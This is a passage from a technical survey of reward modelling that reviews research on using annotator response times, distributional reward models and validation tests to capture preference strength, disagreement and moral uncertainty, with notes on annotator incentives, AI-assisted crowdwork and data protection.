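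The paper claims that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but its proof covers only a simple one-layer model. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's feature weights from enough choices. The food experiment is more persuasive than the proof because it used real response times and found a useful gain from a small number of answers.

### Ranking answers by speed

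ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, makes the weakest assumptions. It uses only the order of each annotator's response times, so it does not need the drift-diffusion model or an estimate of anyone's threshold.

The method sorts a group of comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps between the preferred and rejected options. The table shows the paper's example with possible gaps.

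| Comparison | Response time | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 s | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 s | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Anchor | none | 0 |

The anchor is an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. If the reward model favoured the option the annotator rejected, that comparison would have a negative gap and fall below the anchor, which increases the loss. The anchor therefore teaches the model which option people prefer, while the order of the other rows teaches it how strongly. (In practice, the method would put comparisons 2 and 3 in separate groups, because their times are tied.)

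The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It imagines filling the ranking from the top, with each remaining comparison's chance of coming next equal to

exp(its gap) / (sum of exp(gap) over everything not yet ranked)

For the gaps in the table, the probability that comparison 1 comes first is 5.47 / 13.30 = 0.41. The probabilities for the next three places are 0.35, 0.48 and 0.62, and only the anchor is left for last place. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 0.043, the product of these four, and the loss is −log 0.043 = 3.15. If the reward model had the same four gaps in reverse order, with the largest for the slowest answer, the loss would be 5.03. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be 1.30 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which comparison has which gap.

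If a group contains only one comparison, the ResponseRank loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer can therefore mix answers that have response times with answers that don't.

Suppose a group contains one fast and one slow answer, and both gaps start at zero. Bradley–Terry training would push both gaps up equally hard, while ResponseRank pushes the fast answer's gap up four times as hard as the slow answer's. ResponseRank's loss can always fall further if both gaps grow and the fast answer's gap stays larger. The method therefore gives the slow answer a smaller gap, but does not aim for any particular probability, such as 0.6.

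In simulations, ResponseRank matched the performance of Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data. The advantage was smallest with noisy response times generated by the drift-diffusion model. In that case, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%.

### Three signals on the same data

Besides simulated response times, Kaufmann and colleagues tested real ones from MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot replies. Each of the 10,461 pairs has four annotations, which include the time taken and whether the preference was clear or slight. They trained reward models on one randomly chosen annotation per pair and used three signals to rank the comparisons by strength of preference: agreement among the four annotators, the strength the annotator reported, and response time. As a control, they also ranked comparisons at random.

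The table shows average scores over 30 training runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

| Signal used for ranking | Score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Agreement | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

Agreement clearly helped. The gain from stated strength could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Response times did no better than random order, and both made the model worse than ignoring strength. On new pairs from MultiPref itself, accuracy was 72.4% with response times, 72.2% with random order, and 70.9% with Bradley–Terry, so almost all of the gain over Bradley–Terry came from the training method, not the response times.

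Agreement has an advantage in this comparison because it draws on four people's answers, while the other two signals come from one person. The agreement score also includes stated strength, because a slight preference counts half as much as a clear one. Stated strength has only two levels, and annotators gave more slight preferences than clear ones, so a third of the comparisons had no partner to rank against and used ordinary Bradley–Terry training instead. A scale with more levels might do better.

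Kaufmann and colleagues also tried turning the agreement scores into soft labels. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which was not significant, while ranking by the same scores raised it by 3.0. A developer who has a good measure of strength should therefore test both methods. Ranking requires a fairly clean signal. When they shuffled half of the agreement scores, the model did worse than one trained without the scores, although rankings of only two comparisons were much less affected by the noise.

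The researchers suggest that response times failed because of how MultiPref recorded them. The recorded time covered the whole annotation, during which people also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their preferences. Someone with a strong preference who wrote a long justification would therefore look hesitant.

Reading time was probably another problem. Within one annotator's answers, the typical correlation between response time and text length was 0.47. The correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.08, and it weakened to −0.05 in comparisons of texts of similar length, because longer replies tended to produce slightly less agreement.

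These correlations do not rule out a link between a person's speed and the strength of their own preference. Agreement depends on the views of four people, and someone with a firm minority view may answer quickly on a pair that divides the others. To test the researchers' explanation, a developer could collect new comparisons, timing only a simple choice between two replies before asking people to rate and justify it. If real times still did no better than shuffled ones, the rating questions would not explain the result.

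### From preference strength to moral uncertainty

In these five papers, response times helped when researchers simulated them or when people made simple choices about money or food. The only test of real times on long texts found no benefit, and none of the papers tested moral cases. Some moral cases, such as choosing between two kidney patients described by a short list of features, are closer to the simple choices because they take little reading. Judging a long story about a family quarrel is more like comparing two chatbot replies.

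Even if response times measured preference strength perfectly in moral cases, they would not measure moral uncertainty. A small r could come from an annotator who is confident that two claims are equal or from one who can't tell which is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people can also choose slowly when they value both options highly and the options conflict. A choice between two grave duties and a choice between two trivial favours could therefore have the same r, although only the first would trouble most people.

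A large r does not prove certainty either. Ruth, who has a credence of 0.7 that A should have the kidney, will still pick B nearly every time if she thinks wrongly passing over B would be much worse than wrongly passing over A. She may also choose quickly, so we can't tell from her response time whether she is confident that B should have the kidney or thinks a mistake about B would be worse.

The extra step is to find out how preference strength relates to credence. For a sample of cases, the developer could ask annotators for separate credences in A, B and a tie, how bad each possible mistake would be, and whether missing facts made them hesitate. The developer could then check whether a small r predicts divided credences after controlling for stakes and factual doubts. Without this step, a reward model trained on response times can at most estimate how strongly people prefer one answer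 to another.

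## Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model that gives each output a single score can't show whether people agree about that output, even if the model learned its scores from response times. Suppose people rate a chatbot's advice on a family inheritance dispute from 0 to 10. Everyone gives reply A a 5, while half give reply B a 9 and half give it a 1. When people compare A with B, half choose each, so a reward model trained on those choices gives both replies the same score.

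Comparisons with other replies would show the difference between A and B. Suppose everyone gives reply C a 4 and reply D a 6. Then A always beats C and loses to D, while B beats each of them half the time. No single score for B fits these results. A distributional reward model outputs a spread of possible scores, which can be narrow for A and wide for B.

### What ordinary training does with disagreement

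*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed or what day it was. The paper proves that when hidden context affects the answers, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any option any score.

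The result holds because, at the loss's minimum, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the option that wins more often must end up with the higher score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the same training more generally as finding the single-score model closest to people's choice probabilities in KL divergence, even if no set of single scores could produce those probabilities.

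Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Topic of the reply | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Average win rate |
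|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 90% |
| Campus life | 4.5 | 1 | 3.8 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 20% |

The reply about the grant has the highest average value but the lowest Borda count, because a comparison counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the low-income students claimed to prefer campus life to essay tips, they would cut the leading reply's win rate from 90% to 80%.

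Ordinary training ranks options by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. It can rank them incorrectly when some options are more divisive than others, which is probably true in moral cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. They don't assume that average value is always the better target, since it could give too much influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

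Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much the missing information can reduce average value. They assume that each person assigns every option a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which β measures how reliably they choose the option they value more. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value when β = 5, or about 92% when β = 1.

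The limit is higher when people choose less reliably because how often they waver shows, over many answers, how strongly they prefer one option. If they never waver, their answers show only which option they prefer. Gölz and colleagues point out that a developer could recover a person's values by collecting many of that person's answers to each pair.

### Learning a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two kinds of distributional reward model. The mean-and-variance version gives each reply an average score μ and a spread σ, and treats its possible scores as a bell curve. The probability of choosing A over B is then

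P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and the square root is the spread of the difference between the two scores. Suppose A has a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.5, B has a mean of 5 and a spread of 4, and C has a mean of 4 and a spread of 0.5. A beats C 92% of the time, but B beats C only 60%.

The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, such as 50% to a score of 1 and 50% to a score of 9. It calculates P(A over B) as the probability that A's score is higher plus half the probability of a tie.

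In a test with artificial data, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. For the other options, half the population assigned a value of twice the number and half assigned zero, so the average value equalled the number. The option at 0.9 therefore wins only half of its comparisons, while the option at 0.7 wins 80%. Ordinary training ranked options by their win rates, which placed the divisive options too low. The distributional models predicted a wide spread of values for the divisive options.

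The researchers also used real comparisons of chatbot replies, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. When they trained the mean-and-variance model on one kind of comparison, differences between the replies' means accounted for 89% (helpfulness) or 77% (harmlessness) of the variance in scores. The figure fell to 53% when they combined the two kinds, which showed that the model was missing relevant information. The spread in a reply's scores would remain however much data the model had, so it does not represent ignorance from a lack of data.

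### Finding divisive replies

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested distributional models on real disagreements. They used MultiPref, the data set on which Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5. Annotators favoured different replies in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

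Few of these disagreements were about ethics. In samples from the two data sets, reply length contributed to 38% and 44% of disagreements, format to 20% and 32%, and an unclear request to 20% and 22%. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. One of these refusal disagreements concerned acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. A model trained on such data mostly learns where tastes in writing differ, so the spread of its output might not be wide for a morally divisive case.

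Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model also learns from the strength of each preference. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two replies' scores as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each label to its share among the annotators. The table compares this model with others on two tasks, predicting which reply annotators prefer and finding divisive pairs, where some annotators significantly preferred one reply and some the other. The score for the second task is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair above a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

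| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: finding divisive pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: finding divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, strength labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
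| Classifier predicting the share of each rating | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

In the single-score models, a small gap between two replies' scores did not indicate that people disagreed, even when the model had learned from every annotator's label. The distributional models did better, but the best one on MultiPref still ranked a divisive pair as less divisive than an agreed one almost four times in ten. That might be good enough for choosing which cases to show to more people, but it is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular case is divisive.

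### The missing scale

The probability of choosing the better of two replies is Φ(0.5) = 0.69 whether their means differ by 0.5 with a total spread of 1 or by 1 with a total spread of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A spread of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself.

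This makes it hard to compare one moral case with another. Annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt, so the predictions would also stay the same if every mean and spread were doubled for a prompt about kidneys but not for one about inheritance. Only the way the network generalises between prompts connects the two scales. A developer who used the spreads to rank cases by controversy could therefore get the order wrong.

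Labels for preference strength help because they have fixed boundaries. With the boundaries Zhang and colleagues used, the two models from the start of this example predict different labels.

| Label | Gap 0.5, spread 1 | Gap 1, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 34% | 20% |
| Tie | 34% | 17% |
| B slightly better | 14% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 2% | 11% |

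Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels, called anchors, on individual replies. The anchors record whether a reply's score passes a low threshold and a high one, such as "acceptable" and "good". Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people find a reply acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean must be 1 and its spread 1. If 69% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is still 1 but its spread is 2. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve below which those two shares lie,

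spread = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low threshold + spread × z₁

In the experiments, however, the anchors came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. One judge's score either passes a threshold or doesn't, so it doesn't show what share of people would call a reply acceptable or good. The spread the model learns from these anchors partly reflects how hard the judge's score is to predict, which is different from how much people disagree. To measure human disagreement, a developer would need to ask several people whether each reply is acceptable and whether it is good.

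Fang and colleagues trained models on four data sets with split votes. After training on MultiPref, the anchored models scored 78.4% to 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors. Using half the anchor labels worked nearly as well. But the judges' labels also contain information about which replies are good, which none of the comparison models received, so the gain may not come from fixing the scale. On a second benchmark, one anchored model scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for a model trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry. Neither benchmark tests whether the learned spread matches human disagreement.

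### Distributions with several peaks

A bell curve has only one peak, so if half of the annotators give a reply a 9 and half give it a 1, the best-fitting curve is a wide hump centred on 5, a score nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this with diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, they add random noise to a reply's score and teach a small network to predict the noise, given a language model's representation of the reply. To score a new reply, the network starts from a random number and removes noise in ten steps. Repeating this from 32 random starting points gives 32 scores, which can cluster around both 1 and 9.

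They tested the diffusion model on HelpSteer2's individual ratings, using a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings formed separate clusters for 28.2% of replies. The Wasserstein distance measures roughly how far the model's scores would have to move to match people's ratings. It averaged 0.804 for the diffusion model and 1.030 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every reply. For correctness ratings, the diffusion model also did better on this measure, but the baseline did slightly better on two others.

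The model's output had several peaks for 37.6% of replies whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Several peaks are therefore more common when people disagree, but they also appear for more than a third of the replies on which people nearly agree.

The human clusters are uncertain too, because each reply has so few ratings. Suppose four people's ratings all come from a single-peaked distribution, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the scores from 0 to 4. There would still be a 39% chance that nobody chose some score between their lowest and highest ratings. Many more people would have to rate each reply to show that it divides them into camps.

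When the training data contain only comparisons, Wang and colleagues make up the scores, always setting the preferred reply's score 1 point above the rejected reply's. If half of the annotators chose a reply, its target would be 0.5 in their comparisons and −0.5 in the others. The model could then learn a distribution with two peaks even if every annotator had found the choice close.

### What the spread contains

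A wide spread could come from annotators who firmly disagree, who waver, or who weren't paying attention. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count random variation in a person's judgments as hidden context, along with lasting differences between people. A network also learns a wide spread if it can't distinguish two replies that people rate differently.

Annotators waver when they compare chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called one reply slightly better. The sample is small, and switching to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, these answers were less consistent than those for the most evenly split kidney pair,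 about 81% of which matched.

Annotators may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. In the kidney case, "fair" could mean keeping to the queue or helping whoever would benefit most. Repeating the question would not reveal this, since each annotator might apply their own meaning consistently. The developer would have to ask annotators what they meant or define the word for them.

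*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot show whether people firmly disagree, waver, or have no preference and pick only because they must. All three can produce identical data, so a better reward model would not help distinguish them.

As in the kidney studies, asking people the same question repeatedly separates lasting disagreement from wavering. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain identifies those who have no preference. The theory assumes that such people choose at random when they have to answer. But in the coin-flip experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, almost everyone who flipped a coin on one question would apparently have picked the more popular patient if forced to choose. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that identification gets harder if forced answers are not random, and they tested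 their methods only on synthetic data.

### Separate spreads for wavering and disagreement

A reward model could represent wavering and disagreement separately by splitting each person's score for a reply into three parts:

score = average over people + this person's lasting difference + variation on this occasion

Let B be the spread of lasting differences between people and W the spread within a person from one occasion to the next, both measured on the difference between two replies' scores. The share of people who choose the first reply is

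Φ(average gap / √(B² + W²))

An ordinary mean-and-variance model can learn at most the total variance, B² + W², where B² is the variance between people and W² is the variance within one person's repeated answers. Asking each person the same question more than once shows how the total divides between the two. When the average gap is zero, so that people split evenly, the chance that one person gives the same answer twice is 1/2 + arcsin(B² / (B² + W²)) / π, with the angle in radians.

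| Share of variance between people | Split | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50/50 | 86% |
| 50% | 50/50 | 67% |
| 10% | 50/50 | 53% |

For the most evenly split kidney pair, the formula attributes a little over 80% of the variance in the underlying scores to disagreement between people. Disagreement accounted for only 61% of the variance in the answers themselves, because a small shift in an underlying score can flip an answer.

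To train this model, a developer needs to know who gave each answer and on which occasion. Many people should answer the same case at least twice. Repeated answers determine the ratio of B to W but not their scale, so some annotators should also say whether each reply is acceptable and whether it is good. If people's views drift over several weeks, the model also needs a term for time.

Researchers who study consumer and travel choices already have models of this kind. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (Krueger, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which each person has a usual weight for every feature of the options, and the weights vary around it from one choice to the next. In the kidney studies, such a model would estimate how much people differ in the importance they give to a patient's dependents, and how much that importance changes within one person.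 In simulations, Krueger and colleagues' new method for fitting the model was 2.8 to 17.7 times faster than two existing methods. The model needs a list of features, which the kidney studies have. For free text, a neural network would have to supply the features.

Some reward models have parts of this structure. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts a shared score with a separate calibration for each annotator. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses data from 1,500 people to jointly estimate shared scores and how reliably each person follows them, with reliability based on traits such as familiarity with language models. Someone with consistent but unusual values would look unreliable in such a model, because their answers would often contradict the shared scores. Neither model uses repeated answers to estimate how much people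 waver and how much they disagree with each other on each case.

Even a model with both spreads would miss some moral uncertainty. Ruth has more credence in A but picks B because of the stakes. Her W would be close to zero, as if she had no doubts. To record her credence, the developer would have to ask her for it and train the model to predict it as a separate output.

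## Testing whether the signals measure moral uncertainty

Someone has to approve graded moral labels before they are used to train a model. A grade of 0.6 may reflect an annotator's doubt about who should get a kidney, or only that she was reading slowly, tired or using a chatbot. Six tests can help distinguish these causes, if the developer decides beforehand which results would count as failure. Psychologists have long argued over another measure that infers attitudes from response times.

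### The Implicit Association Test

Researchers use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to infer attitudes and stereotypes from how quickly people sort words or pictures. In one version, people press the left key for male names and career words, and the right key for female names and family words. Then the keys for male and female names swap. Someone who sorts faster under the first arrangement is scored as associating men with careers.

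Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled results from many studies of the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Scores were fairly consistent within a session (0.80), but a person's scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.50. They consider this adequate for studying correlations across many people but problematic for diagnosing individuals. A developer who softens a label because of one response time is attempting something even harder, since each IAT score averages many responses.

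The IAT also predicts behaviour and judgments only modestly. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis that covered politics and consumer choices as well as social groups, found an average correlation of 0.274. Two later meta-analyses covered only behaviour towards social groups. Oswald and colleagues (2013) found a correlation of 0.140, and Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) found 0.097, so scores explained about 1% of the variation. In the 2009 analysis, self-reports were better predictors overall (0.361), but the IAT was better at predicting behaviour between Black and White people.

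Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) defend the test in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, arguing that the 2013 figure is low because it includes correlations that nobody had reason to expect. When they applied their own inclusion rules to the 2013 data on Black–White race tests, the average correlation rose to 0.204. They add that small effects can matter to society if they affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. The critics reply in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the IAT is still a poor predictor of discrimination in every analysis.

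A score can also be stable because of something other than what it is meant to measure. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023) used statistical models to separate the processes behind people's responses on the race IAT. The processes that help people respond accurately were fairly stable between occasions, but the racial associations that interest researchers were not. An annotator's response times could likewise be consistent because she always works carefully, regardless of how uncertain she is.

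### Test 1: later changes of answer

The developer records the signal in one session and asks the same people the same questions a week or more later. The signal fails this test if people switch answers equally often whether or not they hesitated the first time, or if it does not improve predictions of their later answers.

Suppose people change their answers on 14% of cases when asked again, and slowness has a correlation of 0.10 with changing, about as strong as the IAT's link with behaviour in the 2018 meta-analysis. If half of the answers count as slow, people will change 17.5% of the slow ones and 10.5% of the fast ones. Over 100,000 cases, this difference would help the developer choose which to ask again, which gives some support to the argument that small effects can matter. But people would still repeat more than four in five of their slow answers, so slowness is weak evidence about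 any single label.

Detecting this difference reliably (with 80% power) takes about 760 repeated answers. With 500, the developer would miss it almost four times in ten.

A signal that passes this test identifies unsettled answers but misses some moral uncertainty, because someone who is torn and always uses the same tie-breaker will never switch answers. The developer should also compare the signal with annotators' stated credences for a small sample of cases.

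### Test 2: length, reading speed and position in the session

Next, the developer checks whether the signal still predicts switching after controlling for text length, the annotator's reading speed and how far into the session the case appeared. The signal fails this test if it no longer predicts switching.

Case length could account for a correlation between response time and switching. Suppose that correlation is 0.20, longer cases take longer to answer (a correlation of 0.50), and people switch more on longer cases (0.40). Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, so no correlation between response time and switching would remain after controlling for length. If the original correlation were 0.35, about 0.19 would remain.

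Position in the session is only a rough guide to an annotator's state. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful or distressing work could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging their answers would not remove the bias. They have not yet tested this hypothesis. They note that preference data sets usually lack records of workload, breaks and what annotators saw earlier, so whoever approves the data should ask for these.

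### Test 3: shuffling

The developer shuffles the signal among each annotator's answers to cases of similar length, then rebuilds the labels and retrains the model. If the shuffled signal works about as well as the real one, the improvement did not come from hesitation. With 19 shuffled versions, a useless signal would have a 1 in 20 chance of performing better than all of them.

Response times should be shuffled only within each annotator's own responses. Shuffling them between annotators would also remove information about who is slow, so the real times might outperform the shuffled ones only because they help identify annotators.

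A similar control using random rankings showed that the accuracy gain on new pairs from MultiPref came from the ranking method. Kaufmann and colleagues think this method reduces overfitting.

The comparison should measure how well the model predicts the spread of people's answers, because accuracy can miss serious damage to the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that halving a model's reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, but that this corruption barely changed the standard measure of accuracy.

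### Test 4: agreement between the signals

If response time, reported difficulty and wavering all reflect moral uncertainty, they should tend to rise together across one annotator's cases. They fail this test if they show little or no correlation after allowing for noise. For example, if response times have a reliability of 0.5 and difficulty ratings 0.8, their expected correlation would be only √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63 even if both measured the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then indicate moderate agreement (0.30 / 0.63 = 0.47), while 0.05 would indicate almost none.

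Response times can also suggest more doubt while confidence ratings suggest less. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people label themes in conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. In the main comparison, average time per item rose from 54 to 78 seconds with the suggestions, possibly because of an added question about them, but people reported more confidence in their answers.

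Slow answers alone don't show that annotators who say they are certain have doubts they can't or won't report. Some researchers expected the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to reveal unconscious attitudes that differ from what people say. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no evidence that it measures separate, implicit attitudes. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* did find that IATs added slightly to predictions from self-reports. A developer who suspects hidden doubt needs evidence of this kind, such as slow answers predicting that annotators will later switch their answers, even among those who said they were certain.

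### Test 5: adding a conflict or only words

An experiment can separate the effect of moral conflict on the signal from the effect of a case's length. The developer writes several versions of a case and randomly assigns each annotator to one. The signal fails the test if adding irrelevant words raises it as much as adding a moral conflict does, or if adding the conflict does not raise it. A version with factual doubt shows whether the signal is specific to moral questions. The results in this table are invented.

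| Version of the kidney case | Words | Median time | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on every feature | 60 | 14 s | 2.0 |
| The same, plus irrelevant details | 90 | 20 s | 2.1 |
| A is better, but B has waited six years longer | 90 | 25 s | 4.4 |
| A is better, but doctors disagree about A's survival | 90 | 25 s | 4.3 |

The irrelevant details add 6 seconds to response time and the moral conflict adds 5, so raw response time can't distinguish between them. Difficulty ratings rise with the moral conflict and hardly change with the extra words, but they rise almost as much when the doubt is medical. They measure doubt in general well, but the developer would have to ask separately whether the doubt was moral.

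Ghafouri and colleagues made a related comparison with existing harm ratings. Besides the equivalent prompts, they used four pairs in which one prompt should count as more harmful. People rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher about 8% of the time. The researchers also counted differences of 16 to 30 points in the right direction as marginally inconsistent, even though such differences could be reasonable. Developers should predict the direction of a change without setting an arbitrary limit on its size.

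### Test 6: comparing groups of people

A ten-second pause may mean something different for an annotator reading in a second language than for a native speaker. Psychologists call a measure invariant if it works the same way in every group. To test for this, the developer compares people from different groups whose answers have the same signal level. If one group later changes its answers much more often than another, the signal is not comparable between them.

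Suppose native speakers switch answers 18% of the time after pausing ten seconds longer than usual, and second-language readers switch 9% of the time after the same extra pause. Applying a single rule to both groups would soften the second-language readers' labels too much. A difference in the groups' average levels does not count as failure, because one group may really find the cases harder.

Older annotators may respond more slowly or more cautiously. For someone who uses a screen reader, response time may depend mostly on how fast the software reads the text aloud. The developer should keep these annotators' answers and confidence ratings, because excluding the annotators would also exclude their moral views. If there are too few of them to calibrate their response times, the developer should leave out only the times.

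Cultures may differ in how willing people are to say they are certain, and a translation of "difficult" may suggest effort in one language and distress in another. Repeating the question would not reveal these differences, so the developer should interview some people in each language about what they understood the question to mean.

### Pay, time limits and deliberate slowness

Even a valid signal can stop measuring moral uncertainty when conditions change. An annotator who earns 10 cents a case makes $30 an hour if she takes 12 seconds per case, but only $15 if she takes 24. Piece-rate pay therefore discourages people from pausing over hard cases. Hourly pay removes this pressure, though some people may then work slowly for other reasons.

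A time limit cuts off the longest pauses. With a limit of 20 seconds, someone who needed 21 and someone who needed 60 look the same. Limits may also make people settle for less evidence before answering.

If annotators learn that the developer treats slow answers as thoughtful, they can wait before clicking. If they learn that slow answers get softer labels, those who want more influence can answer quickly and report complete confidence. Greenwald and Lai report that few people work out how to fake an IAT score by themselves, but most can do it once someone tells them to slow down in one part of the test. Annotators who share tips could spread a similar trick quickly. Pay and access to work should not depend on response times, and the developer should check for sudden changes in the pattern of response times between batches.

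### Answers written with AI help

The most direct evidence on AI use is fairly reassuring. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 of their submissions on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Participants used ChatGPT for 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase from December 2022 to February 2026. This figure may understate AI use because most of these people also used other AI services, or overstate it for Prolific as a whole because all of them used ChatGPT at least weekly.

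Existing safeguards would miss much of this AI use. About 55% of AI-assisted submissions involved subjective answers, such as attitudes or evaluations, and 53% involved restricted formats, such as choices or ratings, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment. Instructions clearly prohibited AI for 60 of the submissions with a payment decision, and researchers approved all 60.

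Other studies report more AI use, mostly in written answers. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, keystroke records suggested that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in 2025 had used AI or outsourced answers in some other way. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found that AI-generated answers increased markedly after 2022 in seven surveys. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Such a figure counts occasional and frequent users equally, so it can be much higher than the share of affected submissions.

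AI help could distort all three signals. Consulting a chatbot takes time, which looks like hesitation, and its answer may make the annotator more confident. If the annotator asks it again, it may give the same answer and hide the annotator's wavering. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people adopted so many of the model's suggestions that the distribution of labels changed significantly.

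Some developers let annotators use AI. People labelling preference data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a suite of reward models, could consult leading language models. The developers discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't determine which response was better. Discarding these pairs may be sensible for collecting clear preferences, but it removes the cases that a study of uncertainty needs.

Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of the workers in their data made 64% of the assisted submissions. They recommend looking for patterns across each worker's submissions as well as checking individual responses. A developer can also record when annotators paste text or leave the window, but this means collecting more data about their behaviour.

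### Consent and data protection

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, response times are personal data if the developer can link them to a person, even if a code replaces the name. Moral judgments may reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, and unusual response times may reveal a disability. The regulation specially protects information about beliefs and health, and usually requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis for using it.

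Before annotators begin, they should know that the software records how long they take, what the developer will infer from those times, who will see them and when the developer will delete them. Annotators should be able to refuse timing and still do the work for the same pay, since consent means little if someone could lose the job by refusing. The developer should also tell them the last day they can withdraw and keep their data out of a trained model.

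Removing names may not make the data anonymous. Thirty choices, each between two patients, allow more than a billion patterns of answers, so one person's full set may be unique. Anyone able to match it to answers she gave elsewhere could identify her.

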